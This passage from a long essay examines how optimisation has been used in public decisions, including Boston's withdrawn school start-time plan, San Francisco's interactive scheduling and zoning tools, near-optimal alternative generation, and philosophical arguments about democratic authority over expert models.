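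None of the four aims measured how much a school's start time changed or how early young children would start. The score could have included both as penalties on individual schools, and even the difficulty of having children at two schools as a penalty on pairs of schools. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), which models a different district, includes a penalty proportional to the number of minutes each start time changes. Bertsimas and colleagues had found that Boston could have later high schools and earlier elementary finishes "at little to no cost". That was true of the transport budget, but families bore burdens that the score left out.

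### The opponents' case

More than 80 people signed up to complain at a School Committee meeting on 13 December, and over 8,000 signed a petition. One mother, Susan Lombardi-Verticelli, told the committee that "you asked us what we wanted. And you went ahead with what you wanted", according to WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017). She objected that nobody had thought about young children waiting for a bus at 6:30. Antonia Rodriguez, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school care she already couldn't afford.

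Many opponents supported later start times for high schools but objected to how the district had consulted them about the rest of the plan. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, in a statement carried by the Boston Teachers Union, said officials had never asked parents whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in return. The alliance also said no parent at the meetings had known that more schools would start at 7:30 or earlier. According to the Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), the district replied that it had spent 18 months on outreach and held 17 meetings. Both accounts can be true, since people can support a goal at a meeting without knowing what trade-offs it will require.

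Parents at the Henderson school objected because it was due to open much earlier, even though the district had promised exceptions for schools like it with many medically fragile students. One family had to organise their child's afternoon feeding and schedule a nurse, according to WBUR's *bps reschedules start times parents push back* (2017).

Civil rights groups also opposed the plan. In the Lawyers for Civil Rights *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations backed later start times for high schools but said no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children. They argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so they would find it harder to manage a school day that ended at 1:15 or 1:55, or to pay for care afterwards.

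The district had presented the new timetable as fairer. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, said that under the old one 10 per cent of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of Black students and 27 per cent of Latino students. Under the new timetable, just under half of the elementary students in every group would start that early. If Chang's figures also describe elementary schools, as the context suggests, the plan closed the gap by making early starts more common in every group. It would then score better than the old timetable on the gap between groups but worse on how the worst-off group fared.

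The district's analysis of students of all ages was more favourable. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman reports that about 54 per cent of each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, whereas only 39 per cent of white students had done so before. Older students probably gained most of the better times.

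On 22 December Chang withdrew the timetable, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The teachers' union welcomed the decision but told the Dorchester Reporter (*BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*) that it was difficult news for schools that finished after 4:10 and for families who had looked forward to later high school start times. Chang left the job six months later.

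### The researchers' account

Bertsimas and colleagues called the families' concerns legitimate and said they could become new objectives. They also hoped that optimisation would free leaders from "the political whims of special interest groups". They gave a fuller account to Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, who had signed an article against the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, although white families made up about 15 per cent of the school population. The researchers had expected some unhappy families at every school, but not such a large reaction. They could have added limits to prevent extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30.

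Ito came to think that parents had never seen the trade-offs, so the gains sounded vague to them compared with a specific loss. Ito believes they would have agreed that the timetable was better overall if they had understood its purpose. That is a guess, and the photograph is weak evidence for it because it shows who protested, not who would have lost. Response rates to the district's survey were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, so the district knew least about the families it most wanted to help. Goodman allows that too many people may have found the change unacceptable, however well officials explained it. She suggests that the team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, though the resulting timetable would have been somewhat less equitable.

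### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020, San Francisco's chief of school operations asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. A 2019 California law required most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00, and the district had until autumn 2022 to comply. Its schools started at up to 18 different times. The schools were teaching online because of the pandemic, and the district planned to reopen them in autumn 2021 with a new timetable.

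Delarue told the University of Virginia's Darden business school that the team had learned in Boston to care less about finding the best timetable and more about letting people who know the district explore what is possible. With Sébastien Martin, also from the Boston team, and Zhen Lian, Delarue built a simpler approximation of bus costs, which let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They generated a few thousand good timetables and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials could tick boxes to impose conditions and see which timetables remained.

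Officials worked out their objectives as they went, by looking at timetables and adding conditions. In the researchers' theoretical model of such a project, officials and analysts delay each other, because the analysts need to know what is wrong with the last plan and the officials need to see the next one. Reducing this dependence helps more in the model than making either team work faster.

Many timetables in the spreadsheet were only "good enough" on bus costs, and a strict search for the frontier would have discarded some of them. Keeping them makes sense when the objectives are still changing. A timetable that costs slightly more than another may become undominated once somebody notices that it lets nearby schools finish together, just as bus network F returned to the list when the council counted disrupted passengers.

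By April 2021 the district had assigned its schools start times of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools finished at the same time, so their teachers could train together. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' paper on the project, reports new schedules for all 133 schools and annual savings of more than $5 million. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the same three start times.

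How much say families had is less clear. The paper describes policymakers using the tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) also lists principals and parents among its users, but gives no figures for how many took part or what they changed.

### What families thought

In spring 2022 the district emailed a survey to families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools, which teach children from kindergarten to about age 14. Participation was voluntary (SFUSD, 2022). The survey did not include high school families, although the state law was intended to improve teenagers' sleep.

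In *Surprise?*, a student project at Georgia Tech, Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses, mostly from parents. The average satisfaction with the new times, excluding 531 blanks, was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
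| Parents who got their first choice of time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |

If nearly everyone who rated the times also ranked them, these averages imply that between 39 and 63 per cent of respondents got their first choice. Families also tended to dislike later starts. Each minute a school moved later was associated with a drop of 0.031 points in satisfaction, or about 0.9 points for half an hour.

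Reweighting the answers to match the district's students raised the average by no more than 0.04. But reweighting can't correct for differences between parents who answer surveys and parents of the same background who don't. Response rates ranged from below 10 per cent at some schools to nearly 50 per cent at others.

The researchers' abstract describes a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, and INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 approved. These larger figures may count everyone the district invited, in which case fewer than a quarter replied. An average slightly above neutral doesn't by itself establish that a majority approved. The journal's editors wrote in their *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* that satisfaction rose, but a single survey taken after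 the change can't show that. INFORMS also credits the new times with improving teenagers' well-being, but the results it reports are savings and survey answers, neither of which measures sleep.

### How much two cases can prove

Drossman and colleagues write that Boston's attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded, and that San Francisco's interactive tools addressed that problem. That may be right, but the cities differed in many other ways.

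| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | the district's own policy | a state law with a deadline |
| Schools at the time | open | online, preparing to reopen |
| Schools with new schedules | 105 of 125 | all 133 |
| Earliest of the main new start times | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Notice before the change | about nine months | about four months |
| Researchers' experience | first attempt | had seen Boston's fail |

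The size of the changes may matter most. Some Boston schools would have moved by more than two hours. In Drossman and colleagues' sample of ten San Francisco schools, the old start times ran from 8:00 to 9:30, so none of them could have moved by more than 100 minutes. San Francisco's officials could also cite the law when anyone asked why the times had to change, and the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines. San Francisco's spreadsheet may therefore not explain why its timetable succeeded and Boston's failed.

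Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* reports that other districts have made similar changes and kept them. San Francisco's researchers say its change of start times was the first in America to be driven by optimisation. If so, the other districts made their changes without optimisation.

Drossman and colleagues ran a more controlled test of one part of the argument, that people find better plans through repeated exchanges. Language models played principals, parents and officials, each with a hidden score for every possible timetable for the ten schools. Another language model, which could run an optimiser, searched for the timetable with each character's highest score. It succeeded 65 per cent of the time through conversation and 17 per cent after a single exchange, even when the character tried to explain everything at the start. Because each character had fixed preferences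 and dealt with the program alone, the experiment supports interactive tools for finding out what one person wants, but does not show whether they help a city whose residents want different things.

### Drawing attendance zones

San Francisco has also used interactive optimisation to design zones for elementary schools. Families would choose among several schools in their zone. The school board approved the idea in December 2020 without fixing any boundaries, and the district planned to start using zones in 2026–27. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, describe a process in which stakeholders state the limits a map should meet, a computer looks for maps that meet them, and the stakeholders then tighten or relax the limits. The limits in the published case study came from working closely with district staff.

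At first the researchers included several measures of balance in the objective, along with compactness. This confused people, who couldn't tell how much each measure counted or why the computer had suggested a particular map. The team therefore kept compactness as the only objective and turned the other measures into limits. For example, each zone had to have nearly the same number of schools, and its students' average socio-economic score had to stay within 12 to 15 percentage points of the district's. A limit can hide how much it worsens the objective, but people could adjust these limits and see how the map changed. They also learned that no map met all of the district's ideal limits, which included exact racial balance.

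Balanced zones don't guarantee balanced schools, because families choose among the schools in their zone, so the researchers simulated those choices under each map. Only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students attending them. A map with 18 smaller zones placed many more children in schools within half a mile of home, so stakeholders still had to choose between integration and short journeys.

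The limits on racial balance covered white, Asian and Latino students but not African American students, who make up only about 5 per cent of students and are hard to spread evenly across zones. A map could therefore meet every racial limit and still concentrate African American students in a few places.

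## Whether policy design is a mathematical problem

The researchers who drew San Francisco's school zones had a computer optimise one objective and let people debate the constraints. Boston's bus routes were also designed using optimisation, but they needed less debate because few people object to taking the same children to the same schools in fewer buses. How much of policy design is mathematics therefore probably depends on the policy.

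People disagree mainly about the inputs to the computation: the objectives, the exchange rate between them and the list of options. Some want a public body to set all of these in a published formula. Others want analysts to lay out the possibilities and a legislature to choose. Some doubt that the problem stays the same long enough for anyone to specify it. Others think a decision has authority only if the people it binds had a fair share in making it.

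### A published formula

In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 life-saving measures in the United States. They estimated that the country spent $21.4 billion a year on them and saved about 56,700 lives, and that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could save about 60,200 more. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman later objected that many of the expensive measures were regulations the government had never put into effect, so the true gain was probably smaller. But the argument doesn't depend on the size of the gain. A government that pays $10 million to save a life on the railways but refuses to pay $1 million to save one on the roads is making the same mistake as a bus council that gives up more boardings for coverage in one part of town than in another. Applying one stated measure of welfare to every decision would avoid this mistake.

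Outsiders can also check a formula. When transplants for patients with blood type O fell in 2023, registry staff could trace the problem to a published score within months, which would have been much harder if each hospital had used its own judgement. Danielson reports that some politicians avoid explicit weighting because it could expose a hidden preference for a project or an interest group, and that experts have opposed it to protect their influence. This resistance suggests that explicit weights constrain people, although Danielson lists other reasons for it, such as a lack of time and training.

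It is less clear that interest groups find a formula harder to influence than individual decisions. Schmid argues in *Economic Analysis and Efficiency in Public Expenditure* that every step of benefit-cost analysis, from defining the products to pricing them and allowing for uncertainty, involves conflicts of interest that only a political choice can resolve. A group that can't influence one decision may therefore try to influence the formula used for all of them.

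Politicians can skew a cost-benefit test even when its discount rate is public, as Congress did with American dams. In 1974 it wrote the discount rate for federal water projects into law and let many older projects keep a rate of 3.25 per cent, while the budget office was using 10 per cent for most other federal spending. A dam that yields $1 million a year for 50 years is worth about $24.6 million at the lower rate and $9.9 million at the higher one, so a dam costing $15 million would pass only at the lower rate.

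Kloumann and Tygert think that when people disagree or try to game the system, a government often does better to set boundaries and react quickly when something goes wrong than to maximise a score. They accept that a single score may be enough for a simple problem, such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner. Prohibitions are a good way to prevent known harms, but the council would still have to choose among bus plans A to E, which are probably all legal.

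### A legislature that sets the exchange rate

The Harvard Water Program tried to keep the formula while leaving the political choices to politicians. The political scientist Arthur Maass directed it for ten years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Professor Maass Dies at 86*. The programme brought together engineers, economists and political scientists to study how to design whole river systems, partly by computer simulation. The geographer Gilbert White, in an interview in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, recalled that its participants felt they were part of "a new mode of thought".

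In *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Maass (1966) argued that economists had concentrated on national income when many public projects were meant mainly to redistribute it. Maass wanted Congress, prompted by the executive, to set a trade-off ratio between national income and redistribution, which planners would use to design projects. Suppose one irrigation scheme adds $10 million a year to national income and directs $2 million of it to poor farmers, while another adds $7 million and directs $6 million to them. The second scheme gives up $3 million of income to direct another $4 million to the farmers. Planners would choose it if Congress valued a redistributed dollar at more than 75 cents of national income.

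The economist Robert Haveman replied a year later in a comment also called *Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Haveman 1967). He agreed that redistribution mattered but doubted that Congress could play this role, because its membership keeps changing and, as a group, it is neither rational nor consistent. The ratio would therefore shift over time. In the example, a Congress that chose 80 cents would start the second scheme, and a later one that chose 70 would have preferred the first. Elections are meant to allow some of these shifts, but a dam takes years to build and can't keep up with them.

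Haveman also questioned whether planners could measure redistribution well enough to use a ratio. Irrigation in the West helped the farmers who received the water, but George Tolley had estimated that it displaced one southern farm worker in twenty. A planner who counted only the project's direct benefits would have missed those workers.

The Senate had already tried something similar in the mid-1950s. Angered by the budget office's rules for evaluating water projects, it resolved that its own committees would prescribe the criteria. According to Haveman, it became "completely paralyzed" trying to write them. In the next Congress, agencies were told to report on projects under many criteria and let Congress choose.

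Haveman told this story as a failure, and it counts against the idea that a legislature will announce a ratio in advance. But the resulting request was close to a request for a frontier, since members wanted to see how the projects did in several respects before choosing. The danger is that a member who can choose the criterion afterwards can find one to justify almost any dam. Analysts can limit this by identifying projects that fail under every plausible criterion. In Haveman's study of $2.5 billion of Corps of Engineers projects, about one in five was unacceptable even with a substantial allowance for redistribution.

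### Brokers and mapmakers

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) is the best-known account of how an adviser can leave the choice to others. Pielke distinguishes advisers by what they do to the range of options. For the bus council, an "issue advocate" would argue for plan B, a "science arbiter" would answer factual questions such as how many people would board under plan B, and an "honest broker" would set out all the plans and their effects. Pielke mainly criticises the "stealth issue advocate", who pushes a favourite option while claiming only to report the science. He thinks a diverse committee is usually a better honest broker than one person, because individuals have blind spots.

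In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) compare researchers to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. Edenhofer had co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. But Edenhofer and Kowarsch reject the arrangement in which politicians first state the goals and experts then find the means, because learning what the means would do can change people's minds about the goals.

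In their hypothetical example, a government wants to limit warming to 2°C at the lowest cost and chooses a carbon tax with subsidies for renewable energy. These lead to large plantations of energy crops. Clearing land for the crops releases carbon, which undoes some of the benefit, and competition for farmland raises food prices. The government then has to add food security to its objectives and may reconsider the 2°C target. Assessors who follow this model therefore explore several complete pathways with the people affected, publish them for public debate, leave the decision to politicians and later check what the chosen policy did.

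Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that the selection of pathways could bias everything that follows. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving politicians and other stakeholders in the selection and including pathways that reflect opposing values. How well this works depends on who takes part, and they do not specify the practical arrangements.

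### A pathway that relied on an untested technology

Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, examine a case in which the researchers mapping the policy options seem to have changed the course policy took. In 2007 climate researchers were choosing a few standard pathways for future greenhouse gas concentrations. They defined each by its heating effect in 2100, in watts per square metre, and had to decide whether the lowest should be 2.9 or 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, which relied on growing energy crops on a vast scale, burning them for power and burying the carbon. Nobody had tested this technology at anything like that scale.

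Some participants argued that leaving out the 2.6 pathway would itself be "policy prescriptive", because governments would then never see that future assessed. A committee checked the pathway for technical soundness, and four modelling groups reproduced it, all with the same technology at the centre. The pathway then joined the official set. Beck and Mahony point out that these tests assessed logic and calculation, whereas the IPCC's older scenarios also had to be socially plausible.

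Models that calculate the cheapest emissions pathway tend to schedule carbon removal late, because they discount future costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $200 in 60 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that counts as about $11 today, so cutting a tonne now is worthwhile in the model only if it costs less than that. At 2 per cent it counts as about $61, so many more early cuts are worthwhile. The discount rate is partly a judgement about how much future people matter, and a politician who sees only the finished pathway may not know that anyone made that judgement.

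Beck and Mahony argue that the 2.6 pathway made the 2°C target look achievable, helped to justify the 2015 Paris Agreement and made large-scale carbon removal a respectable policy option. The pathway also shifted work from the present generation to later ones, and from today's high emitters to whoever will have to remove the carbon. Its influence on the Paris Agreement is hard to establish, because nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without it. Governments had already adopted the 2°C goal in 2010, and Beck and Mahony themselves report that the European Union had been asking modellers for low pathways, so politics was also influencing the modelling.

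The case is still a serious problem for the claim that analysts merely inform, because leaving the pathway out would also have influenced politics. The analysts could still have been less one-sided. A few scenarios reach 2°C with little or no carbon removal, at much higher cost. Analysts could present one of these beside the cheapest pathway and state what each assumes about land, technology and future generations. Beck and Mahony want the IPCC to examine such social consequences openly. Beck and Oomen (2021), in *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation*, continue the criticism by studying how the IPCC came to rely on one family of models in its self-declared role as mapmaker.

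### Problems without a fixed statement

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, made a more basic objection in 1973. They called problems such as a chess puzzle or an equation "tame", because everyone can agree on what the problem is and recognise a solution. They argued that most social problems are "wicked" and have no definitive statement, since each way of describing them implies a remedy. If poverty is a lack of skills, the answer is education, and if it is a lack of jobs, the answer lies in the economy. Planners also have no complete list of options and no point at which they can say they have finished. They can't experiment freely either, because each attempt changes people's lives.

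An analyst can't optimise an ill-defined policy problem until someone has defined it precisely, and defining it involves the most important decisions. People in the field recognised this early. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, an operations research paper from the 1970s, attributes the limited acceptance of formal optimisation in public work to vague objectives and ill-defined problems.

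Rittel and Webber's distinction between tame and wicked problems is too sharp, though. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that public problems differ in degree rather than falling into two kinds. A single project can also contain both tame and wicked problems. Boston's bus routing problem was about as tame as a public problem gets, but the same researchers, working for the same district, found that setting school start times was far from tame. A useful sign of a wicked problem is that people keep changing the objectives after they see the results.

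In *Social Multi-Criteria Evaluation* (2002), the economist Giuseppe Munda tried to build a method for the less tame cases. Researchers first study a place's institutions and history to find out who has a stake. They then use interviews, surveys and group discussions to develop options and criteria. They make one table of how each option scores on each criterion and another of how each option affects each group, and they return to earlier steps as they learn more.

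In Troina, a small Sicilian town that had plenty of water but where many people believed it was scarce, this approach gave two different results. Carrying on as before ranked almost last on the criteria, but most of the powerful groups in the town rated it medium or high, which helps to explain why nothing changed. An ordinary frontier would have shown only how the options scored on the criteria. The top-ranked option, a public information campaign, surprised everyone. Munda reports that the mayor supported it despite the political risk and lost the next election.

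Another study, of a proposed ski development in the Catalan Pyrenees, showed how much depends on whom the analyst asks. People living nearby expected more tourists and money, while conservationists in Barcelona opposed the project because it was next to a natural park. Some residents were afraid to disagree publicly with their employers or neighbours, so the researchers needed anonymous questionnaires and private interviews to learn what they thought.

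Munda argues that giving weights to criteria means giving weights to groups in society, so researchers should work from a few clear ethical positions, rather than take the weights from whoever attends a workshop, and show the ranking under each position. Suppose a council judges a plan on three economic criteria, one social and one environmental. Weighting every criterion equally gives the economy 60 per cent of the weight, while weighting the three dimensions equally gives it a third. The council can debate those two positions much more easily than thousands of combinations of weights.

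Munda also rejects exchange rates, and prefers methods in which a gain on one criterion can't fully make up for a loss on another. Such methods typically compare options in pairs to see which does better on more of the weighted criteria. This protects minority concerns, but it treats criteria rather like voters, so majority cycles can return, and large differences may count for little more than small ones. Another question is who authorised the researchers to choose the ethical positions. Munda relies on transparency and professional ethics, but transparency lets people see a bias without giving them any power to correct it. He admits that the Pyrenees team argued at length about limiting the influence of members with strong ecological convictions.

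### Good policies inside the frontier

The engineer E. Downey Brill argued in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979) that models always leave out important elements of a public problem, so the best plan may lie inside the computed frontier, among the plans that the model classifies as dominated.

Leaving out an objective could often make undominated policies appear dominated. Of 100 policies with independent random scores on three objectives, about 14 are undominated on average. If the analyst measured only two of the objectives, about 9 of those 14 would appear dominated. With four objectives, about 28 policies are undominated on average, and about 23 of them would appear dominated if the analyst measured only two.

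Adding the missing objective would solve the problem if anybody knew what it was. Brill's answer for when nobody does was to use models to generate alternatives and stimulate people's ideas. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, developed ways to do this. In the best-known version, which they called "hop, skip and jump", the analyst would work like this for the bus council:

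1. Find a good plan by ordinary optimisation, such as D, with 70,000 boardings and 84 per cent coverage.
2. Decide how much worse a plan may be and still deserve attention. With a slack of 10 per cent, any plan with at least 63,000 boardings and 75.6 per cent coverage qualifies.
3. Among the qualifying plans, find the one that has least in common with D, for instance by using as few of D's routes as possible.
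4. Repeat the search, avoiding the routes in every plan found so far, until the new plans stop being very different.

Let xⱼ be the amount of service on route j, K the set of routes that earlier plans used, and s the slack. The computer minimises the sum of xⱼ over K, subject to fₖ(x) ≥ (1 − s)fₖ(D) for every objective k. This treats the objectives as constraints and makes the new plan as different as possible from the earlier ones.

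With only seven plans to search, this brings back G, which D narrowly dominates. Residents might notice that G keeps a direct bus to the hospital, which nobody had thought to measure. Starting from B with the same slack brings back F, the present network, but a slack of 5 per cent does not.

Energy planners now use this approach widely. Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown applied it in 2021 to a model of a fully renewable European electricity system. They found a large range of possible investments that cost no more than half a per cent above the minimum. Even at 10 per cent above the minimum, the system still needed onshore or offshore wind, along with some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid. These results are more useful to a government than a single cheapest plan. If residents object to turbines on the hills, ministers know they can build offshore instead but can't do without wind altogether.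 In 2022 Bryn Pickering, Francesco Lombardi and Stefan Pfenninger extended the idea to Europe's whole energy system and produced 441 carbon-neutral designs within about 10 per cent of the lowest cost.

The choice of slack is still a weakness of the method. Evelina Trutnevyte compared the development of Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest path a model could find in hindsight, and estimated that the actual cost was 9 to 23 per cent higher. A search with 10 per cent slack could therefore have missed what Britain did. The extra cost may have bought things the model left out, such as public acceptance, or it may have been waste, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. This is the main risk in Brill's argument generally, since anyone can defend a bad plan by saying that the model omits its virtues. It seems fair to ask the defender to name those virtues and, if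 possible, measure them.

### Authority and the power to reverse

Even a perfect model would leave some political philosophers unsatisfied, because they think a decision's authority depends partly on who made it and how. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines asking an expert who does know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His point is that knowing the answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it.

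Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should have an equal say because everyone is fallible and tends to see the common good from their own position. If one group decided for the rest, however sincerely, the others would have good reason to think it was neglecting their interests. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. In Christiano's account, citizens choose society's aims, and politicians and experts design policies to achieve them.

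That division of labour looks a lot like the one between a council and its analyst, and it has the weakness that Edenhofer and Kowarsch identified, which is that people often can't settle their aims until they have seen what the means involve. It also gives considerable power to whoever prepares the options. For example, the planners could leave B off the list they give to the five council members whose median favourite it was. If the members then vote honestly and equally, D beats every other remaining plan, including A by three votes to two. The town gets 22,000 fewer daily boardings and 20 points more coverage than a majority would have chosen, even though the vote was fair and the frontier was accurate for the listed plans. An equal vote is therefore not enough if members can't add options or ask why one is missing.

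In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to any arrangement that expects citizens to defer blindly to people they can't control, including experts and citizens' assemblies whose decisions bind everyone else. A hundred residents may reach a wise view after six weekends of discussion, but the other residents haven't heard the reasons and may not accept them. Lafont would rather use assemblies to start a wider debate, and stresses that citizens must be able to challenge a policy and receive a proper answer, in court if necessary.

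Giving people reasons they can contest is a demanding test for optimisation. A parent who is told that moving their child's school start time by half an hour saves four buses can dispute the figure or say that four buses aren't worth it. A parent who is told only that the program found the new time best has no reason to contest. Analysts can usually supply the more specific reason by rerunning the search with the parent's preferred time fixed and reporting what gets worse.

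Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Munda warns that politicians can use both scientific studies and public participation to avoid responsibility. A frontier creates the same temptation, because officials can blame the model and analysts can say they only supplied options. It helps if one named body adopts the policy and publishes its reasons for choosing that point on the frontier over nearby points.

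Finally, people need to be able to change their minds. The 2025 change to the lung score lapses after a year unless the board renews it, so a mistake in the rule can be allowed to expire, though nobody can reverse the deaths it may cause. Building a dam or closing a hospital is harder to undo. An analyst can report what it would cost to abandon each option after five years, which most frontiers leave out.

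The quality of the decision still matters. Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a council could decide by tossing a coin, since that treats everyone equally. In Estlund's view, democratic decisions have authority partly because the process tends to do better than chance, by standards that no reasonable person could reject. Good analysis is one way to help the process do better than chance.

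### Where evidence could help

Supporters of all these views could accept replacing F with B if boardings and coverage were all that mattered. Several of their disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate.

A published formula makes most sense if people know their priorities before they see the options. The limited evidence available suggests that they don't. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling ran a workshop for Colorado water managers, apparently the source of the finding that most participants changed their choice when they saw more objectives. They also report that the revised choices often diverged. The changes favour mapping over a fixed formula, but the divergence gives little reason to hope that a good map will end an argument. A larger experiment could show the same options to officials and ordinary residents, and test whether their new priorities last for months.

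To look for signs that agencies bend formulas, researchers could examine the distribution of projects' benefit-cost ratios. If agencies estimate honestly, the ratios should be spread fairly smoothly around the passing mark of 1. A large cluster just above 1, with few projects just below, would suggest that somebody had adjusted the figures, although agencies may also drop failing projects early or improve them until they pass. Comparing the estimates with what finished projects delivered would help distinguish these explanations.

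Small experiments could also test how the frontier influences officials' choices. Researchers could give groups of officials frontiers from the same model, some with the near-optimal alternatives and some without, and record how often they choose a policy from inside the frontier and what reasons they give. If officials almost never choose one, Brill's worry matters less than it seems. Researchers could also use project records to measure how often public bodies change their objectives after seeing results. If objectives changed often in housing but rarely in bus routing, for example, a government could safely hand most of the work on bus routing to an optimiser.

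Evidence does less to settle questions about authority. Suppose two similar towns adopt the same bus network, one by a vote after public debate and the other by a formula, and surveys find their residents equally content. Estlund would want to know which procedure makes better decisions over many cases, and researchers could try to find out. But Christiano and Lafont would not accept the surveys as proof that the town that used the formula treated its residents properly, because people can be content with a decision they should have helped make.
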